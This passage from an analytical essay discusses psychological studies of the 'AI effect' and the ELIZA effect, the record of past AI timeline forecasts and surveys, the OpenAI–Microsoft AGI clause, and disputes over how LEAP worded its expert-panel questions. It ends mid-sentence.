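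In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article about the AI revolution, and the other half read one about the remarkable traits of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to rule out other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to raise the ratings. The experiments had 5,111 participants in total.

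Santoro and Monin call this result the "AI effect", but their participants rated how essential attributes are to being human, whereas McCorduck and Tesler were complaining about what people count as intelligence. Participants who had read about AI also rated attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic, as highly as those who had read about trees did, although the researchers had expected lower ratings. If people downgraded whatever machines could do, these ratings should have fallen. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to AI by putting more weight on what it can't do, but they give only weak support to the idea that people value an ability less once AI has it.

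LeCun's reply to Musk about self-driving cars looks a bit like the behaviour Santoro and Monin noticed, but LeCun's standard wasn't new.

A later set of experiments in China, reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), did find a downgrade. The experiments concerned agency, defined as the capacity to think and act. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

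| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots have a high level of agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have a low level of agency | 5.20 |

Psychologists often measure such differences in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. The people who read about impressive robots were 0.46 standard deviations below those who read nothing and 0.59 below those who read about the limited ones, both medium-sized effects. A second experiment, with 350 people, found a similar gap. The second and third experiments found no change in how essential people thought feelings and desires were, so the pattern is the reverse of Santoro and Monin's.

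The rating scale is a problem because it asks about humans compared with robots. If you have just read that robots are good at planning, you might reasonably decide that planning is essential for robots too, and move your answer towards the middle without changing your mind about people. Xu and colleagues suggest that their result differs from those of earlier studies because those studies used abilities that machines have long had, such as computation and detecting sounds. That is true of some items on Santoro and Monin's list, but the list also includes logic, language and communication.

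They also tested whether the effect came from a feeling that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring. In the second experiment, this feeling accounted for about a fifth of the total effect (0.082 of 0.42 points on the scale). In the third, with 330 people, they tried to produce the feeling directly. Some participants read that robots' behaviour was enough to show that they have agency like ours, and others read that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The ratings were 4.63 and 4.84 respectively. This difference is small, and the experiment can't show whether it came from pride or learning, because the two texts changed what participants believed about the facts as well as how threatened they felt.

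Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about agency and feeling before and after showing them answers from a language model. Afterwards, participants thought agency and feeling were less uniquely human, but rated their own abilities higher. The sample was small, at 133 people according to pilyoung's summary of the study. If the result holds up, people may be willing to give up some of humanity's special status while defending their own.

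The clearest sign of pride comes from art. *Defending humankind* (2023) found in four experiments with 1,708 participants that people like the same artwork less, find it less creative and feel less awe when they think an AI made it. The bias is stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative, as we would expect if pride were the cause. Since the artwork is the same, the machine's work can't be worse. One could object that creativity depends partly on how something was made, so it matters who made it. But this objection explains the lower creativity ratings better than the loss of awe.

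Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, tested something closer to Turing's suggestion that people see less intelligence in a machine once they know its rules. Some of his 529 participants read a news story that described language models in human terms, and others read one that described them as computation. The description made no difference to how much mind they attributed to ChatGPT. This is weak evidence against the explanation from learning, because a metaphor in a news story is much less informative than what Kasparov learned about the pawn, and many participants had probably heard both descriptions before.

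No experiment has compared all three explanations on the same task. On present evidence, learning best explains the reaction to Deep Blue, absorption explains what happened to reading machines and algebra programs, and pride probably explains some of the reaction to AI art. Pride may also have affected how people reacted to Deep Blue, but learning gave them a good enough reason without it.

### When it is fair to change the test

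A person who drops a test after a machine passes it may be reasoning well. Suppose that before 1997 a chess fan named Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that IBM's next computer has general intelligence. She thinks a computer with general intelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of beating the champion, and one without it only a 1 per cent chance. If the computer wins, she should be about 91 per cent sure that it has general intelligence (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009)).

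Then she learns that a computer can play superbly by searching through enough positions. She now thinks that a computer without general intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of winning. After the same victory, she should be only about 17 per cent sure that the computer has general intelligence (0.09 divided by the sum of 0.09 and 0.45). She was right to move the goalposts, because she found out that the test was easier than she had thought.

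Even if Ruth never learned how the computer works, its victory would be some evidence that the test was easy and some evidence that the computer was intelligent. She can't count only the first. If she decides after every success that the test must have been easy, no test result could change her mind.

Her new standard also has to apply equally to people. Monin told Simmons that critics often dismiss each advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. Someone who thinks a machine can't be intelligent because it imitates has to explain why a child who imitates can be. Hofstadter's remark about Kasparov meets this requirement, since he could say how the two played differently.

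Judgments about machine intelligence are easier to trust when people say in advance what would satisfy them. French's objection to the Turing test deserves more trust because he made it when no machine was close to passing. The bet Marcus offered Musk about 2029 also set its test in advance. If AI can cook in any kitchen by then, Marcus can't easily say that cooking was never a sign of intelligence.

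Deep Blue was also unusually easy to dismiss as a general intelligence, because it did nothing except play chess. Critics can't say the same of a language model that can write a legal letter and work on a proof. They can still point out that its abilities are uneven, but each time a model learns another unrelated task, it gets harder to argue that it has learned a separate trick for each one.

### The ELIZA effect

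People also make the opposite mistake of crediting a machine with intelligence it lacks. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. The program had no information about any subject people typed about. If someone typed "My boyfriend made me come here", it found a familiar pattern, changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and asked, "Your boyfriend made you come here?"

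Weizenbaum found that people confided in his program ELIZA. He later wrote that he hadn't realised how even very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of its output became known as the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter gives the small example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", though nobody who thinks about it believes the machine is grateful.

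Some users may have been less deluded than Weizenbaum thought. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many people avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA, to keep the illusion going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, compares this to playing along with a story. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has said that her father missed the human need in his users' response and treated the response as evidence of stupidity.

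Weizenbaum's paper introducing ELIZA also contains one of the earliest descriptions of the AI effect. He wrote that once somebody explains a program plainly enough, its magic crumbles, and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to see ELIZA this way, because he rightly believed it wasn't intelligent, so he explained how it worked.

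The same person can therefore be impressed while using a program and unimpressed after learning how it works. Expectations also matter. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes an MIT Media Lab experiment that found a strong placebo effect. Researchers gave people different descriptions of a chatbot's motives before they used it, and the descriptions shaped what they thought of it. The observer's state of mind, which Turing remarked on, can thus make a machine seem either more or less intelligent.

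Because of the ELIZA effect, growing acceptance of AI also may not mean that people judge it more fairly. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. It isn't obvious whether they judged either one accurately. Even ELIZA fooled some interrogators in the 2025 Turing-test experiments.

People might also accept that machines are like humans by thinking less of humans. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that because chatbots can talk like people, users may infer that people think like chatbots. He presents this as an argument, not a finding, but the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* provide some related evidence. They found that when people see a humanlike mind in an AI with social and emotional abilities, they can come to see other people as less human and treat them worse. This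 didn't happen in the same way when the AI had abilities that no human has. If Capraro is right, people in 2100 might agree that machines are as intelligent as humans partly because they had lowered their opinion of humans.

### Whether chatbots have weakened it

Hofstadter's version of Tesler's line, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, no longer describes how people use the term. Companies call working products "AI", and people use the word for chatbots they already use. O'Toole himself notes that the old attitude may be obsolete. It is harder to tell whether people have become more willing to see intelligence in machines.

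Santoro and Monin ran their experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They have asked whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened by them. Monin guessed in 2023 that the effect was growing, because people were constantly hearing about new achievements. It could just as plausibly be shrinking, since people get used to things.

In 2025, Stone's participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below adults. They rated it lower on feeling than everything except robots. The thinking ratings seem to be evidence against a general refusal to see thought in machines, but they can't show a trend without the same ratings from earlier years. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports that people with more experience of AI identify more strongly with humanity. This might mean that people still see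 AI as a rival group once they are familiar with it, but the finding is only a correlation, and someone can identify with humanity without denying that a machine is intelligent.

Repeating the Stanford experiment today could give a misleading answer. Most people who read the article about trees in 2022 probably weren't thinking about AI, but people who read it in 2026 have also been hearing about AI all year. The difference between the two groups could therefore disappear even if both had permanently changed their view of what makes people special. Comparing the people who read about trees in 2022 with similar people who read about trees now would be more informative.

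A better study would ask people about tasks before machines can do them. Researchers could give a large sample a list of perhaps thirty tasks, including some that machines already do, some they might do within a few years, and some that look distant, such as looking after a toddler for a day. Participants would rate how much intelligence each task takes and say whether they would call a machine intelligent if it did it. The same people would answer the same questions every year. If the ratings fell for tasks that machines had learned to do but not for the others, this would be the AI effect. A yearly record would also stop people from claiming that they had never thought a task difficult.

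To find out why the ratings fell, the researchers could run an experiment whenever a machine succeeded at something new. They would tell some participants that a person had done it and others that a machine had, and explain the method to half of each group. If pride is the cause, ratings of the task should fall as soon as people hear that a machine did it. If learning is the cause, ratings should fall mainly among those who hear how the machine did it, and should not fall at all if the method is as demanding as a person's. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of the four groups, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group, or 700 in all.

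The Riemann hypothesis would have been a good item for the list. Few people would have said in October 2026 that proving it required no intelligence, and it would be useful to know how many say so now. Researchers could start with the Millennium Prize Problems that are still unsolved, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and driving in all conditions.

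## How past predictions of machine intelligence have turned out

Earlier forecasts are one guide to how far to trust a forecast for 2100, and the most famous ones did badly. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 no machine could hold a conversation or drive a lorry. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but a generation later it was still far from solved.

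In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine years, about four times as long, for a computer to beat the champion in a match. If Simon's forecast about all human work is wrong by the same factor, machines will be able to do that work in 2045, close to when many researchers now expect it. One chess match is too little evidence for a correction factor, but it shows that a predicted event can still happen long after the forecast date.

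Simon and Minsky were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In Michie's 1972 poll, the median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with ten surveys since 2005, only two of which produced a longer estimate. But Michie apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so some people who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five.

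### Ninety-five predictions

People quote Simon's and Minsky's predictions because they were wrong, so they make a poor sample. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger one. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. When someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

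The midpoint rule can mislead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, gives the example of one person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the rule could put their predictions fifty years apart.

Experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The main pattern Armstrong and Sotala found was a cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. One explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important, and nobody can check the prediction until late in the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions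 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, resulted from a spreadsheet mistake, as Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The public data had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and its label "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala took the label to mean that the person was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a response also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that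 Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions using four groups, and Grace published the result.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who work on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, as in the 2018 conference survey, but the groups are small. The difference does not show which group is more accurate.

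AI Impacts also disputes Armstrong and Sotala's reason for suspecting that newer predictions have the same faults as failed ones. They had found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and these looked about as far ahead as the whole set did. AI Impacts replies that this comparison is misleading because predictions that look only a few years ahead fail first.

Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2012, all three ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year predictions and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. If the failed predictions and the full set have similar timelines, people's habits probably did change, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong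 and Sotala inferred.

When AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000, though, they looked similar. This is a mild reason to doubt the forecasts, because later forecasters should have learned something in the meantime. The exception was six public predictions from before 1980, which all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

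### Milestones from 2016

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. Grace and her colleagues asked researchers about 32 milestones as well as human-level AI in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In June 2023, Alexander compared the milestone forecasts with what had happened in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows the survey's dates, rounded to the year, and his verdicts.

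| Milestone | 50% chance by | Achieved by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes, 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2022 | No |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | Yes, 2022 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2023 | No |
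| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Yes, 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Yes, 2021 |
| Write a good history essay for a high-school class | 2026 | Yes, 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | Yes, 2022 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | 2034 | No |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems of its own choosing | 2059 | No |

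The researchers' Go forecast was for a machine that learns from only as many games as a human champion has played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, two months before the survey began. But AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life, so its win doesn't show that the forecast was a huge mistake.

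By Alexander's count, the experts' predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and he was astonished at how well they had done. But some of his dates differ somewhat from the published ones. For the history essay, he uses 2023, which makes the forecast exactly right, while the paper gives 2026.

Most of the milestones that were reached came before the paper's dates. This is partly because the survey was scored in 2023, when a milestone dated 2026 could already have come early but couldn't yet be late. The fairest test uses only the first six rows, whose dates had passed. Good forecasters would expect about three of the six to have happened, and two had. The forecasts were respectable but slightly too optimistic, although six cases are very few.

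The predictions in the repeat survey in 2022 were much less accurate. Researchers predicted that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

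Alexander counts nine milestones that came early and none that came late, but this comparison is unfair to the researchers because none could have been late yet. More damagingly, he finds that eight of the 32 milestones came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by then. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three would have come that early.

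The typical predicted date for human-level AI moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. This suggests that the researchers were partly choosing a waiting time that sounded reasonable. Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. The tasks the researchers expected machines to master first also had almost no relation to the tasks machines did master first.

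The forecasters made one large correction in the right direction. By Alexander's figures, they moved their date for machines proving publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Machines now prove important theorems, though it is debatable whether they do so "routinely and autonomously", as the survey required. Either way, 2059 looks far too late.

### Forecasts against benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives a cleaner test, because participants gave probabilities for results that anyone could look up. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of them were about tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

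| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four predictions wrong, so these are not really four separate mistakes. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

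The experts on the institute's later panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake with a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

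The jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest. They make it look like five years' progress in a few weeks, but there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so the total solved by AI models rose from three to five. The forecast was still much too low.

A more recent forecast also looks too late. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters said 2028. Claude Mythos Preview could already do tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from three hours to eight in less than six months. It may be hard to tell exactly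 when that happens, because METR has trouble measuring long tasks.

### Forecasts that were too early

Recent errors have gone in both directions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which predates ChatGPT, looked at 259 questions about AI, using the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life so that the answer wasn't yet obvious. It found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred.

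The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress for 2025 than actually occurred, according to its authors' own grading. A modest difference in speed matters a lot in a scenario that covers so little time. At two-thirds of the expected speed, for example, something two years away takes three years. But the grading covers only the first months of the scenario, and the authors have since returned to 2027 as their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, partly because of METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.

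Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has changed his forecast far more than this over a longer period. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median year for AGI at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 at the end of 2022. The first two dates are reconstructions from probabilities he gave for 2040. He foresaw how fast language models would improve well before most experts did, so these changes are partly to his credit. Still, his median moved by about twenty years within 2020, so anyone who had planned around the January figure would have had to reconsider before the year ended.

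### Why a good short-range record isn't enough

None of these results directly tests a forecast of human-level AI by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts that would show how reliable its methods are. Armstrong and Sotala think this lack of feedback is the main reason to expect poor predictions, since experts do best at tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. Someone who predicts AI for 2060 may never find out.

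Even when we know whether human-level AI was invented by 2100, we will have learned little about who was good at forecasting, because it takes many forecasts to show skill and this is only one. Suppose one person gives it an 80 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent, and you start out thinking they are equally likely to have the right probability. If it is invented by 2100, you should be only about 62 per cent confident that the first person had the right probability (0.8 divided by 1.3).

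Forecasters with a good record on other questions might be better at predicting machine intelligence, but there is little evidence of this so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people who were most accurate on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament did not have consistently different views of the risks to humanity by 2100. Most individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy a lot, but it didn't clearly beat the trend either. Extending a trend can predict next year's score on a test fairly well, but it doesn't show which score would amount to human-level intelligence.

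Progress may also depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of money and effort, and insight, which can come at any time. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and noted that mathematicians seldom predict when major problems will be solved. They thought human-level AI could be even harder to predict, because mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, while nobody knows which insights AI still needs.

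The definition of human-level AI can also change. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a machine comparable to the human brain, and when somebody would be willing to pay for it. Her model gave 2052 for AI that could do everything people can. Two years later her median was 2040. Alexander reports that she moved the date partly because language models had surprised her, partly because she had corrected her model's inputs, and partly because she had lowered the bar for what she was forecasting. The definition could change again over the next several decades.

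Forecasters also select themselves, and this is probably a bigger problem for public predictions than for surveys, because someone who thinks AI is a long way off has less reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. The difference is uncertain because there were few statements to compare, but it is a good reason to trust a survey over a collection of quotations.

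### How to adjust a forecast

Alexander warns against using this record to support what one already believes. A sceptic might add thirty years to current forecasts because Simon was too optimistic, while an enthusiast might subtract fifteen because AI succeeded at the Mathematical Olympiad sooner than expected. But if forecasts are unreliable, human-level AI could come much earlier or much later than they say, and forecasters have usually already tried to allow for the biases their critics mention.

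The main adjustment should be to widen the range. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the middle half of the LEAP experts' forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Given how far earlier forecasts have moved, a careful reader might put the chance that AGI arrives in those years at 35 or 40 per cent instead of 50.

More of the probability removed from the middle should go to the years before 2039 than to those after 2065, because since 2022 forecasters have mostly expected progress in mathematics, programming and written exams to come later than it did. The shift should be moderate, because human-level AI by LEAP's definition also requires reliable work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and companies can't train AI for that as easily as for a test. There is less reason to shift for definitions that include physical work, since researchers in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry before they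 could write essays, but essay writing came first.

The 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 needs less correction. General distrust of long-range forecasts is a reason to move it towards 50 per cent, while the recent errors are a reason to raise it. These roughly cancel out, but nobody can measure either well, so 70 or 90 per cent would also be reasonable given the record.

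## Who would decide that it had arrived

The 80 per cent forecast that LEAP's experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute is, strictly, the chance that most of the panel will vote that AGI exists. The panel could fail to recognise a machine that met the definition, or accept one that didn't. Other groups could make the same mistakes, and there is no agreed authority to announce that human-level AI has arrived. Most of those who might try to announce it have a stake in the answer.

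### Developers and the Microsoft contract

The companies that build AI know most about their own models, but they also sell them. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made their claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, no one was obliged to check them. A few months earlier, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft, its biggest investor, under which a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel of experts.

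*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract worth so much, and the two companies reportedly agreed on the $100 billion profit test in 2023.

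The panel came in with a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but that independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer other developers access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.
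- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.

Microsoft's rights to the models now ran until 2032 whatever the panel decided, but its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on whether the panel had verified AGI. Quartz (2026) gives that share as 20 per cent, or $2 billion for every $10 billion OpenAI earned.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. This protected well against a premature declaration, because Microsoft had good reason to look for flaws in one, but less well against the AI effect, because Microsoft would also have had a strong financial reason to argue that whatever the machine could do wasn't really intelligence. The panel's only role was to verify, so it apparently couldn't have declared AGI if OpenAI had kept quiet. The announcement didn't name the experts,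 explain who would choose them or include the definition they were to use.

In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the agreement. Under the current terms, which Microsoft (2026) published that day, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took this to mean the clause no longer applied, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel and OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI.

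The panel had existed on paper for six months when the companies dropped it, and there is no public sign that it ever had a declaration to judge. According to The Decoder, the immediate reason for the new talks was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. The companies did not drop the panel because of anything they had learned about machine intelligence.

### Taking one philosopher's word for it

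Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, forecasters have little money at stake, but they still need a way to tell who was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly when feedback is slow and long-run outcomes are hard to measure. One solution is panel resolution, which settles a forecast by what a named person or group says.

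Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Relying on his judgement avoids having to write a definition in 2022 for machines of a kind nobody has yet imagined, because he can assess the machine once it exists. But his standards could become stricter or looser before then, and he was born in 1973, so he would be 127 in 2100.

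The XPT's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that they used "reciprocal scoring" for long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will predict. A participant was therefore predicting what others would predict that Bostrom would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but they can also score well by sharing other forecasters' mistakes.

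After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly about AGI, which they defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. Participants gave surprisingly low estimates.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | AGI exists by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 21% | 13% |
| All experts | 45.5% | 25% |

AGI had twenty more years to arrive in the second column, so the figures there should be higher. Participants may reasonably have expected Bostrom to accept a machine that fell short of replacing human labour, since he never agreed to use that definition. Some of the difference may also come from who answered, as 78 superforecasters gave the direct forecast and only about 30 gave one about Bostrom. They also had no reward for accuracy the second time. People usually quote the forecast about Bostrom, but it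 is a poor substitute for asking about the machine.

### A share of the votes

A larger panel doesn't depend on one person's opinion or lifespan, but a question about its verdict is easier to word badly. In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the report on the survey presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress rather than a predicted share of the panel.

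In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of the votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70 or 90 per cent, but it is certainly not 55. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted by then. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it did, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51 per cent likely might answer 100 per cent, and someone who thinks it is 49 per cent likely might answer zero.

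In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal imagines a panellist who thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel has a 90 per cent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. Her chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. Even if she thinks the panel has only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in either case, the figure is still 28 per cent.

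Predicting the share of votes is harder still. Suppose she expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. That is about 21 panellists, or 37 per cent (titotal's own figure is slightly lower). If LEAP had used the absolute error instead, her best answer would have been 13 panellists. Hardly anyone would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted that he misread the question.

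Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. The "slow" one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected less progress had no lower option, and may have become more optimistic after reading that this much was slow. The panel's 28 per cent for slow progress is therefore neither a probability nor a measure of how many experts expected AI to stall.

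The institute accepted the main point. It changed the report to read that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and promised to make clear that panellists were picking the closest match of three scenarios. But it defended asking about the panel, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, and a forecast that nobody can score doesn't show who is good at forecasting. Ezra Karger, who works on the project, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' answers is still useful, because researchers can reward him for getting them right. Karger also thought the error didn't greatly affect the results of a long report, and titotal agreed that it didn't undermine the rest.

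Karger is right that some forecasts need to be scoreable, but titotal's reply about Bob is good. A panellist who predicts a 50 per cent chance that the panel will choose "rapid" might trust the panel completely and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or she might think that the panel votes at random. Her forecast alone doesn't show which she believes. titotal suggests asking people what they expect to happen, then asking separately what they expect the panel to say. The institute would have to add only a question or two, and doing so would have prevented the dispute.

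A co-author said in the discussion of the report that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard thought that scenario was close to AGI. If people who follow the subject can disagree that much about what machines could do in 2025, a panel's verdict on whether AGI exists will depend a good deal on who sits on the panel.

### From agreement to arrival

The AGI question from spring 2026 is better because LEAP asked for the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of the majority, but the recognition problem remains. In its heading for the result, the institute wrote that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which again treats agreement that AGI has arrived as if it were the arrival itself.

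An expert who wants to get from one to the other needs two more numbers. The recognition rate is the chance that a majority will agree that AGI exists, if it does arrive before 2100. The false-recognition rate is the chance that a majority will agree even though it doesn't arrive. Then

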